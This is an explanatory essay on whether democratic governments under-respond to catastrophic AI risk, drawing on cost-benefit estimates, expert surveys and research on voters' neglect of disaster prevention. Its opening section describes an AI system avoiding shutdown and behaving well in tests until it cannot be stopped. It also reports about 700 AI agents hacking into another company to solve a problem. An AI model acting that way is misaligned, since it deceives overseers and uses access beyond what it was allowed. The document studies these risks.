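# How democratic governments respond to catastrophic AI risk, and whether visible jumps in capability change the response

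## What would count as under-responding to catastrophic AI risk?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, through misuse, through accident, or because AI systems act against their operators' intentions. The subject entered mainstream politics after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts that hundreds of prominent people signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Governments have since held summits, founded testing institutes and passed some laws. Informed people disagree about whether this is far too little, about right or too much. Elected governments have a reputation for neglecting prevention, because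 voters tend to reward disaster relief more, so people may naturally suspect them of neglecting AI too. Testing that suspicion requires a standard for what counts as too little.

### What the risk covers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, answer questions about biology and summarise a contract. An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps on its own, using software tools, to complete a task. A company might use an agent to contact and negotiate with suppliers, while the staff see only the result.

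Misuse is the easiest danger to picture. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed an AI system for designing safe drugs so that it rewarded toxicity. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX. Somebody would still have to make and spread such a substance, and lack of skill has held back would-be mass killers before. The fear is that a frontier model could supply that skill, especially for engineered viruses, which spread by themselves.

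A catastrophic AI accident can happen without a malicious user. For example, if two rival militaries automate their cyber defences, one system could misclassify a fault as an attack and retaliate. The other system could then retaliate too, and the exchange could escalate before any officer can intervene.

Loss of control starts with the difficulty of specifying a system's goal. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites a model that researchers trained to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When the researchers moved the coin, the model still headed right, because it had learned a different goal from the one they intended. This is harmless in a game, but a much more powerful system with a wrong goal would have reason to avoid being switched off, since it could achieve nothing while off, and to behave well in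 tests until its operators could no longer stop it. No system has done this on a catastrophic scale. The Los Angeles Times reported a smaller, related incident in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In the summer of 2026, some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem.

### Why inaction is not enough to prove the charge

A government under-responds to a risk when it does less to prevent the harm than the harm's probability, its size and the cost of prevention would justify. A government with no plan for a nearby supernova is not under-responding, because no plan would help. Showing that a government is under-responding therefore requires estimates of the harm's probability, its size, and how much some available measure would lower that probability.

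Governments already make this calculation for road safety and air pollution. Officials put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, based on what people pay for smoke alarms or the extra wages they demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

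The worst case for AI is the death of everyone in the United States. At $10 million for each of about 335 million Americans, the loss would be about $3,350 trillion. A measure that cuts the chance of that loss by 0.1 percentage points (one chance in a thousand) is worth about $3.4 trillion. If it cuts the chance by only 0.001 points, it is worth about $34 billion. If the measure costs $300 billion, roughly 1% of a year's American output, a government that declines it is under-responding on the first assumption. On the second, the measure costs nearly nine times what it is worth. Officials can't find out by experiment which assumption is true, because the event has never happened.

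Shulman and Thornley apply this method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they borrow the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together, these imply a risk of about 17% over the century, or 1.85% over a decade if the risk is constant. They estimate that a package of protective measures, from vaccine research to arms control, would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

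The rest is arithmetic, and they choose cautious values for it:

- A catastrophe of this size would kill at least five in nine people, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Counting the benefit only at the end of the decade and discounting it at 7% a year brings the sum down to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

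With values they consider more realistic (a 0.5-point cut, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is more than twenty times the cost. They conclude that the United States is seriously underspending on preventing catastrophes, even if one ignores foreigners and future generations.

The 0.1-point estimate is the weakest part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley support it with a thought experiment: among a thousand worlds that resemble ours as far as we can tell, the package would avert a catastrophe in at least one. They call that a low bar and concede that a full defence would need more space. The figure also covers the whole package. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and the calculation doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from that part. Using their cautious values, though, the $10 billion would be worth spending if it cut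 the risk by about one chance in 65,000.

The $10 billion covers research and policy work but not the losses from slowing AI down, which would include delayed medicines and economic growth. The case for funding safety research therefore doesn't by itself justify halting AI development.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that cost-benefit analysis fails when the possible loss is total ruin. It treats a harm that lasts forever as infinite, so any probability of ruin above zero outweighs every finite gain. But an infinite loss would also justify unlimited spending against any conceivable route to extinction, however remote, and would give governments no way to prioritize among those routes. Shulman and Thornley raise a related objection to arguments that rest on the vast number of people who might live in the future. They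 argue that a policy based on such arguments would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject it.

The opposite worry is that the inputs are invented. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the claim that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, examines an earlier calculation by the American judge Richard Posner. Posner admitted that he had "plucked" the accelerator's yearly benefit of $250 million "out of the air", and he arrived at a price of $50,000 per human life. At that price, the 0.1-point cut in the example above is worth about $17 billion instead of $3.4 trillion. This is a good reason not to treat the results as measurements. The calculation is still useful for identifying which input causes a disagreement, and for AI that is mainly the probability.

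### How far apart the estimates are

AI Impacts has polled AI researchers since 2016. In its latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 figures as a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

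These numbers are rough. Only 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and the sample probably under-represents people at the frontier companies, who now publish less. The answers also depend heavily on wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they put the same chance of machines being able to take over every occupation at 2098. The answers depend at least as much on who is asked. An audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a nearly identical question with a median of about 50%.

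The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, used a narrower definition, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert puts the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For 2030, the figures are 0.08% and 1%, respectively. Forecasters of all outlooks agreed that rapid progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt.

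Some of the panel's forecasters also expected warning events to bring protective rules before a disaster could grow that large. Their forecasts were low partly because they assumed governments would act, so a minister who cites such a forecast as a reason for doing nothing undermines one of its assumptions.

A third exercise addresses how much prevention achieves, the input with the least evidence. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts rated 18 of 24 risks as more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic by 2030. When they assumed that organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts, five risks stayed above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030,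 Experts Warn*. So the panel thinks moderate measures help, but more with some risks than others. Its figures are not comparable with those from the other exercises because $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe. The panel also drew on people who already work on AI harms, some of whom nominated themselves.

Individual estimates cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists second-hand figures from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers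 reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. These people know the technology well, but there is no record of past extinctions to check their estimates against.

### Why the same response looks too small and too large

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that governments should build the legal and technical means to stop frontier AI development everywhere, and eventually use them, possibly for decades. Barnett and Scher write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that regards disaster as the default outcome. They believe companies are on course to build systems that far surpass people in every strategically important activity, while nobody understands how such systems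 work inside or has a robust way to steer them. They call light regulation of private developers, roughly today's arrangement, "extremely unsafe". They argue that competition pushes companies to hurry, and that some will openly release models that help people make biological weapons, which are easier to build than to defend against.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach nearly the opposite conclusion in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because new methods must be turned into useful products and organisations must then rearrange their work around them. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which leaves time to notice failures and correct them with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. Against misuse they rely mainly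 on defences outside the model, because a request to write an email often contains no sign of whether the email is part of a fraud. They doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it, so they favour measures that help in many possible futures, such as incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few licence holders, which they think would concentrate power and make society more fragile. On this view, modest rules are proportionate and a halt would be a harmful over-response.

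Much of the disagreement is about whether people will be able to survive the first serious failure and learn from it. If they will, governments lose little by waiting for evidence, but waiting is a mistake if a system can hide its aims until nobody can stop it. The OpenAI agents' intrusion does not settle the question. It is some reason to doubt ordinary safeguards, but it was discovered and fell far short of catastrophe, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

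Agreement on the probability of catastrophe would not settle what counts as under-responding either. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave a median of 10%, but 34% preferred faster development over the next five years, 34% preferred slower development and 29% preferred the current pace. They were far less divided on safety research, with 72% wanting more of it.

The arithmetic supports the same conclusion. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.01%, the ceiling of LeCun's estimate, and a programme of research and testing removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by 0.001 percentage points. This is the cut from the example, worth about $34 billion to Americans alone. Shulman and Thornley put worldwide spending on reducing catastrophic AI risk below $100 million a year, based on an old estimate for 2020. It is therefore fairly easy to argue that a government is under-responding if it neglects cheap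 measures that have a reasonable chance of working. Whether it is under-responding by not imposing a halt or a strict licensing regime depends on which probability one accepts and how much one expects the restriction to achieve.

### Five levels of response

Since people will go on disputing what the right response is, it helps to record separately how far a government has actually gone.

| Level | What has happened | What may still be missing |
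|---|---|---|
| Attention | Ministers or legislators hold hearings, commission reports or sign declarations about the risk | Any promise to change what developers do |
| Voluntary commitments | Companies promise the government to test models, share results or hold back dangerous ones | A penalty for breaking the promise |
| A new public body | The government pays staff to study or test advanced AI | Power to demand access or to stop a release |
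| Binding rules | A law or order obliges developers to do something | Proof that anyone will apply it |
| Enforcement | An authority uses its powers to inspect, fine, restrict or withdraw | Adequate staff, or rules aimed at the right danger |

A higher level is not always a better response. A well-staffed testing institute may lower the risk more than a statute that nobody applies, and strict enforcement of a badly aimed rule may achieve nothing. Governments can also skip levels. On June 12, 2026, the US government enforced export powers it already held, issuing a directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives an even chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. The institute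 did not count the directive as such a restriction because the models were already on the market.

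## Why do elected governments neglect rare, severe threats?

Natural disasters did about $16.5 billion of damage a year to American property and crops between 1985 and 2004. The federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, which compensates victims and pays for rebuilding, and $195 million a year on prevention (which many researchers call preparedness), including flood defences and training for firefighters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), the source of these figures, estimates that a dollar of prevention saved about $15 in later damage. If these figures are even roughly right, the government passed up an excellent investment for two decades.

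### Judging danger by memory

People usually judge how likely a disaster is by how easily they can recall one, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. This works fairly well for common dangers. A driver who has seen several crashes at a junction, for example, has good reason to slow down there. But most people cannot recall a recent example of a rare danger, so the risk feels close to zero until the event happens. It then feels very large for a while, and feels smaller again as memories fade.

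New Orleans went through this cycle twice. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees, but the completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the levees were still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters called hurricane protection their top concern. The two questions differed slightly, but not enough to explain such a large drop.

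Living through a disaster does not seem to be enough to change what people want from government. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) surveyed 2,618 Americans and matched their home counties to records of storm damage and injuries. People from badly hit counties and people who said a disaster had affected their own household were no more supportive of prevention than others. General patience predicted support better than disaster experience did. They suspect that experience teaches people that disasters happen, but not that prevention costs less than repair.

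### Risks that nobody has experienced

Floods and hurricanes recur, so a society can learn from them if it pays attention. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016) that the worst risks don't offer that chance. His title refers to the "tragedy of the commons", in which many people each have a reason to overuse something they share. When a fishing fleet takes too much from a shared sea, its catches shrink, and the owners can agree on quotas before the fish are gone. A catastrophe that has never happened gives no such signal, and the first one may leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

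Wiener names three forces behind the neglect of these "uncommons" risks:

- The unavailability heuristic is the reverse of the habit described above. If people can recall no example at all, they treat the event as if it could not happen.
- Mass numbing is the failure of concern to grow with the number of victims. One trapped child can move a whole country, while a forecast of a billion deaths reads like a statistic.
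- Underdeterrence means that the threat of punishment afterwards does little to restrain people who create the risk. A company can't pay damages larger than its assets, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no court to award them.

Researchers have often found the public more worried than experts about dangers that make the news. For rare, catastrophic "uncommons" risks, Wiener expects experts to be more worried than the public, because they can reason from theory about an event while everyone else waits for an example. This is a particular problem for elected governments, because most voters don't see the danger and so have no reason to raise it.

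He also thinks the best reason to act in advance is that governments can't learn from experience with such threats. Advocates of precaution tend to cite uncertainty instead, but many risks are uncertain, and for most of them a government can try something, watch what happens and adjust. He doesn't conclude that every conceivable catastrophe deserves a large budget, because precautions can create dangers of their own. For example, a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could be misused to push one towards it.

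### What a politician gains and who pays

Even a politician who fully understands a rare threat may have little to gain by reducing it. Suppose a city has a 1-in-100 chance of a severe flood each year. The chance that a mayor's four-year term passes without one is 96% if the mayor does nothing, and 98% if the mayor builds a levee that halves the annual risk. Voters will almost certainly see no flood either way, but a mayor who builds the levee also has to justify a tax rise.

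Timing makes this worse. If the levee lasts fifty years, more than nine-tenths of its expected benefit comes after the mayor's term ends, but the city may have to pay the full cost before the next election. Relief has neither drawback, because the victims know what they lost, who sent the money and when it came.

Prevention is also hard to pass when a few people bear most of the cost and the benefits are spread across many. Suppose the city instead bans building on its floodplain. The ban costs 200 landowners $500,000 each, or $100 million in total, and is worth $100 to each of two million residents, or $200 million in total. The city gains on balance, but each landowner has a strong incentive to hire a lawyer and fund the mayor's opponent, while few residents will give up an evening for $100. In the 1960s, the economist Mancur Olson popularised the argument that small groups with a lot at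 stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Relief again has the advantage, because its recipients are an identifiable group with urgent claims, and taxpayers everywhere share the cost.

The same logic applies between countries when the threat is global. Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. Protection from asteroids is an example. Suppose a defence system costs $10 billion and is worth $3 billion to each of ten countries. Buying it together would leave them $20 billion better off. But no country would buy it alone, each would most like the other nine to pay, and there is no world government to collect the money.

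Free-riding of this kind explains less about large countries than about small ones. If one of the ten had $15 billion at stake, it would gain more than it spent even if it paid the whole cost. Shulman and Thornley's package of protections against global catastrophes passed a cost-benefit test that counted only American lives, so if their estimates hold, other countries' refusal to contribute doesn't explain why the United States underspends.

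### How American voters rewarded relief and ignored prevention

The argument about politicians' incentives assumes that voters reward relief more than prevention. Healy and Malhotra tested that assumption using federal spending records, disaster damage and presidential votes for 3,141 US counties, leaving out Alaska because it doesn't report its results by county. They covered the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and counted spending in the three years before each one.

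Counties differ in ways that could distort such a comparison. Florida has more hurricanes than Ohio, and some counties always vote Republican. Healy and Malhotra therefore used county fixed effects, which remove the influence of anything about a county that stays the same over time, and year fixed effects, which remove the influence of anything that affected the whole country in a given election, such as a recession. They could then test whether the president's party did better than usual in a county when the county received more money than usual.

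Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person went with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in vote share for the president's party, or about $27,000 in relief per additional vote. Prevention spending had no significant effect, and the estimate was slightly below zero. The difference between voters' responses to relief and prevention was statistically significant.

This evidence comes from past data rather than an experiment. Counties that had backed the president's party more strongly also received more relief, which could make relief appear to win more votes than it did. The result barely changed when Healy and Malhotra adjusted for the previous vote and ran several other checks.

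They used the same records to estimate the value of prevention. A 1% increase in prevention spending over two presidential terms was associated with about 0.105% less damage in the next term. Prevention spending averaged $670 million over two terms and damage averaged $47 billion per term, so an extra $6.7 million avoided about $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 per dollar spent. To include savings in later terms, they assumed that each project loses 6% of its value a year as it wears out and discounted future savings at 4% a year, which raised the estimate to about $15 per dollar.

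The $15 is an average over everything the government chose to fund. If officials pick the most urgent projects first, the next dollar will save less, but the return could fall a long way before prevention stopped being worthwhile. Healy and Malhotra calculated that spending another $1 per American on prevention in the run-up to the 2000 election would have cost $291 million and produced a net gain of about $4 billion, if the extra projects had worked as well as the existing ones.

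They offered five explanations for the voters' behaviour and tested most of them:

| Explanation | The idea | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Collectiveness | Relief often comes as a payment to an individual, while prevention usually comes as something shared, such as a levee | Partial support: voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals and ignored relief spent on shared needs |
| Observability and media priming | Rescues make the news and drainage works do not | Voters rewarded large projects no more than small ones, but there were no data on news coverage |
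| Temporal attribution | A defence may prove its worth only after the politicians who paid for it have left office | Voters gave no reward even for projects that began and ended within one presidential term |
| Counterfactual calculation | Nobody can see the damage that would have occurred without the defence | No test reported |
| Shortsightedness | Voters care about benefits now and discount later ones | Relief in the year before an election earned about as much as relief over three years |

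Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Even a levee built within one term shows its value only when the river rises, which may be decades later. Voters who remember a relief cheque for three years may still ignore a benefit thirty years away. Healy and Malhotra nevertheless reached the harsh conclusion that voters "seem interested only in the cure".

### What voters say when someone asks them

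Martin Gilens, Tali Mendelberg and Nicholas Short thought this conclusion went too far, because we can't infer what people want from election results if people don't know what the government has done. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), they asked Americans directly, surveying 2,932 adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. They publicly registered their main predictions before each survey so that they could not quietly change them to fit the answers.

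In 2021, 69% of respondents wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. When respondents were asked about spending levels and reminded that an increase might mean higher taxes, they still supported prevention slightly more than relief. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also ranked prevention first.

Survey respondents often give the answer that sounds responsible, so Gilens and colleagues looked for signs that the answers reflected real opinions. Before mentioning prevention or relief, they asked respondents to write down what came to mind about disaster spending. About 30% mentioned prevention and 33% relief. Those who mentioned prevention were also more likely to favour it later in the survey. When respondents were then given arguments for both sides, support for each kind of spending fell slightly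 after they read the opposing case, and the gap between the two hardly changed.

They also described hypothetical governors seeking re-election. Some had raised spending on prevention or relief, paying for it with higher taxes and cuts elsewhere, and others had refused to. Raising prevention spending gained governors 3.3 times as much support as raising relief spending. The share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief. Healy and Malhotra found the opposite in real elections.

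To check whether people act on these opinions, Gilens and colleagues searched for state ballot measures devoted to preventing natural disasters between 1990 and 2022, and found only 12. Legislatures had put 11 of these to voters at general elections, and 82% of the 11 passed, compared with 75% of all such measures over a similar period. With so few cases, one more defeat would have put prevention slightly below the average. Some of the votes also came soon after a disaster, when supporters could expect sympathetic voters. The result shows that voters will pay for prevention when it is on the ballot, but it is weak evidence on whether they prefer it to other spending.

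Only one measure, California's Proposition 1E, had a statewide poll to compare with the result. It raised $4.1 billion for flood control in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina. In the poll, just under 60% of likely voters with an opinion said they would support it, and it won about 64% of the vote.

Bechtel and Mannino's survey partly supports both positions. People may want less prevention than an economist would recommend, but they want far more than governments provide. Respondents divided $100 million between disaster preparation and relief, and the median respondent gave 48% to preparation. Bechtel and Mannino point out that this is significantly less than half, even though preparation is much more cost-effective than relief. They also found that over 30% of respondents opposed or were indifferent to a dam that would cost $2 million and save about $20 million in a flood. Gilens and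 colleagues compare the 48% with actual government spending. By Bechtel and Mannino's count, federal authorities spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010.

Telling people how much preparation could save also makes them more willing to fund it. When Bechtel and Mannino told some respondents that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion, those respondents allocated about $5 million more to preparedness, from a baseline of about $44 million. This is a modest increase given the size of the claimed savings.

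Politicians seem to misjudge what their voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators thought their constituents cared more about relief, and they gave weight to those perceived preferences. A policy brief on the same research, the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, adds that legislators remained more willing to spend on relief than on preparedness.

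### How both findings can be true

Healy and Malhotra measured votes, while Gilens and colleagues measured opinions, and the two can differ. Political scientists use the word salience for how much an issue weighs in people's attention and votes, as distinct from what they say about it when asked. A person can sincerely want better levees and still choose a president based on the economy, abortion or party loyalty.

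The survey experiment also told voters exactly what each governor had done about prevention, which real elections rarely do. In the run-up to the 2000 election, federal prevention spending came to $1.59 per person over three years. Few voters could have noticed a change in a sum that small, let alone known whom to credit for it. Ballot measures avoid this problem because people vote on the prevention project itself, which may be why prevention does reasonably well there.

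Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief money paid directly to individuals but ignored relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Prevention may therefore fail to win votes for the same reason that many other public goods do, rather than because voters particularly dislike planning ahead.

If politicians mistake voters' silence for indifference, the neglect can sustain itself. A legislator who thinks voters don't care about prevention has no reason to spend on it or advertise it. Voters then hear nothing about prevention and don't reward it, which seems to confirm the legislator's belief. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), whom Gilens and colleagues cite, found that Canadian local officials supported long-term investment more if they believed that voters look beyond the short term.

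Limited evidence suggests that publicity can reduce this neglect. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and residents in preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000 the change in the Democratic vote was 1.9 points more favourable to the party in these communities' counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the chosen places may have differed in other ways. Gilens and colleagues describe an experiment by Mullin and Hansen (2022), who told randomly chosen local officials that a newspaper had covered a flood caused by failing infrastructure. Those officials became more willing to support repairs that required a substantial tax rise.

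Gilens and colleagues conclude that the problem lies with institutions and not with voters. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short tells officials that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, has support from both parties and is clearly explained. These conditions are hard to meet, because legislators can't always arrange bipartisan support and some forms of prevention anger people. In *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini found that members of Congress became more likely to support environmental regulation after a hurricane hit their district, and that this shift was associated with losing votes at later elections. The shift came mainly from members in safe seats, who could lose some votes and still expect to win. Climate policy is unusually divisive,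 so the finding may not apply to levees, but it shows that broad approval of prevention won't protect a politician who backs a contested rule.

Distrust could be another obstacle to prevention. UConn Today describes a laboratory game in which some students played citizens who could pay to prevent a disaster, and others played leaders who knew the true cost and could exaggerate it. Real voters face a similar problem when a minister asks for money to prevent a danger that only specialists understand. Gilens and colleagues accept that the risk of abuse can reduce support for prevention, but their respondents didn't consider corruption a strong reason to prefer relief over prevention.

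The evidence therefore shows that voters aren't hostile to prevention, but not that they will demand it. Most of the failure seems to occur because voters don't learn what officials have done and officials don't learn what voters want. Organised groups and slow bureaucracies can add to the failure even when both are well informed. All of this evidence concerns familiar dangers, mainly storms, floods and epidemics. There may be no comparable public support for preventing Wiener's unprecedented risks, because people have never had a reason to form a view about them.

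### Why governments sometimes do too much

Governments do not always neglect unlikely dangers. The political scientist John Mueller has long argued that the United States spends far more on counterterrorism than the risk justifies. Healy and Malhotra themselves suggest that the large investments in airline security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, may have been excessive.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein traces both overreaction and neglect partly to the same habits of mind. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he explains that people who feel strongly about a bad outcome tend to stop thinking about its probability. Someone deciding how much to pay to avoid an electric shock thinks mostly about the shock and hardly about how likely it is. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* calls this probability neglect and argues that it leads to action bias, a preference for doing something even when the benefit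 is small. A person who ignores probability can give too much attention to a vivid danger with a one-in-a-million chance and too little to a one-in-a-hundred danger that nobody can picture.

After the terrorist attacks of 2001, the federal government spent more on preventing terrorism and less on preventing natural disasters. Excluding a large programme of grants to fire departments, prevention spending fell from $1.59 per person in the run-up to the 2000 election to $0.53 in the run-up to 2004. Including those grants, most of which were related to terrorism, it rose to $3.55. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall in natural-disaster prevention to a shift in priorities towards terrorism.

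Psychology is only part of the explanation, because airport security also suits politicians in ways that a levee does not. Travellers see it every time they fly, so a government can claim credit for it at once. Officials also know that voters would blame them for a second attack of the same kind. Voters evidently can support visible prevention against a danger they remember. Neglect and excess share a cause, but neglect has several others that cannot explain excess, including free-riding between countries and the long delay before a levee proves useful.

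A charge of overreaction needs the same kind of evidence as a charge of neglect. If no attack follows a security programme, the programme may have worked or there may have been no attack to stop. Mueller's critics can therefore appeal to successes that no one can see, as levee builders can. Sunstein advises using vivid examples to draw attention to neglected risks, while remembering that overreaction is also a serious problem. This can help when examples of the danger exist, but it is less useful for a danger that has never occurred. It also gives officials no guide to how much to spend once they have people's attention.

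### Whether non-democracies do better

Several of the causes above don't depend on elections, so they affect autocracies too. Autocrats also judge danger by what they can remember, prefer other countries to pay for global protection, and have their own powerful groups to keep happy, such as the army or state-owned industry. If elections shorten politicians' horizons, autocrats may still have some advantage in planning for rare disasters, since they can build a dam over local objections and wait thirty years for the benefits.

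Autocracies also lack the free press and elections that can push democratic governments to respond to a crisis. The economist Amartya Sen argued that functioning democracies with a free press do not suffer major famines, because the press reports hunger early and governments fear the voters' anger. Besley and Burgess (2002), whom Healy and Malhotra cite, found that politicians in India responded more strongly to crises where the media had a greater presence. Both arguments mainly concern suffering that people can already see, where democratic incentives are strongest, so they don't show that democracies are good at preventing disasters that have not begun. Still, a ruler whose subordinates are afraid to report bad news may not learn of a danger in time to make use of a longer planning horizon.

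## Do the same reasons hold for AI?

Several of the reasons governments neglect familiar disasters apply to AI with little change. Others apply less strongly, and AI also raises political problems that building a levee doesn't.

### Where AI fits the pattern

Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so people have no example to recall when they judge how likely one is. Warnings don't seem to have made up for this. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined what people searched for online. Two of its authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to make AI risk a mainstream public concern. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were close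 to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

Searches are a crude measure, because people can worry about something without looking it up. Still, the timing fits the availability heuristic. Trippenbach and colleagues contrast AI with nuclear war, which the 1983 film *The Day After* turned into a pressing public concern. Its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, whereas people have only science fiction to draw on when they imagine an AI takeover.

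People do experience AI products. In a Gallup poll described in BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025), 71% of those who used tools such as ChatGPT every day saw AI as one more advance that humans will learn to use, compared with 35% of those who never used such tools. Regular use may reassure people, or optimists may use AI more. If use does reassure them, AI risk is harder to guard against than flooding, because people who live beside a river sometimes see it rise, but people learn little from a helpful chatbot about what a far more capable system might do.

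Successful prevention would also be invisible. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% if progress is rapid. A president who halved that risk would raise the chance of reaching 2030 safely from 99% to 99.5%, and no voter could notice the difference. The levee in the earlier example made a larger difference, raising the chance of safety from 96% to 98%. This argument is weaker at higher estimates of the risk. If Marcus Williams's estimate of 70% within three years is right, most governments that did nothing would still be in office when the disaster came.

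Disagreement among experts gives politicians a further reason to wait. Meteorologists agree that another big hurricane will hit New Orleans, even though they can't say when, but AI researchers don't even agree on what to worry about. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which 3,718 researchers answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Only about 3% named existential risk, while more named controlling advanced AI, and many more named how people use AI after it leaves the laboratory. This is consistent with the AI Impacts survey's median estimate of a 10% chance of extinction, because a researcher can hold that estimate and still worry most about something more likely.

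*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) attributes part of the disagreement to differences in how well experts know the main ideas in AI safety. Those least familiar with these ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Unfamiliarity may make experts less concerned, or those who are already worried may be more likely to study the subject. Either way, ministers who want reassurance can get it from well-qualified experts.

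### Where AI differs

A levee may not prevent a flood until decades after the mayor who built it has left office, but AI changes much faster. In March 2026, a slight majority of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) that AI was developing faster than they had expected. A leader who neglects the risk today could therefore face the consequences before the next election, which should make prevention more attractive than it is for floods. But voters see only the progress, and those who don't already connect it with danger will consider a better chatbot good news.

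Some of the people warning about AI also profit from it, whereas landowners on a floodplain rarely campaign for a ban on building there. By October 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). People usually have good reason to believe a warning that goes against the speaker's interest. But an AI company may also benefit if customers and investors believe its product is powerful enough to be dangerous, so some officials suspect the warnings are marketing. President Trump has called the warnings a "hoax", as The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports.

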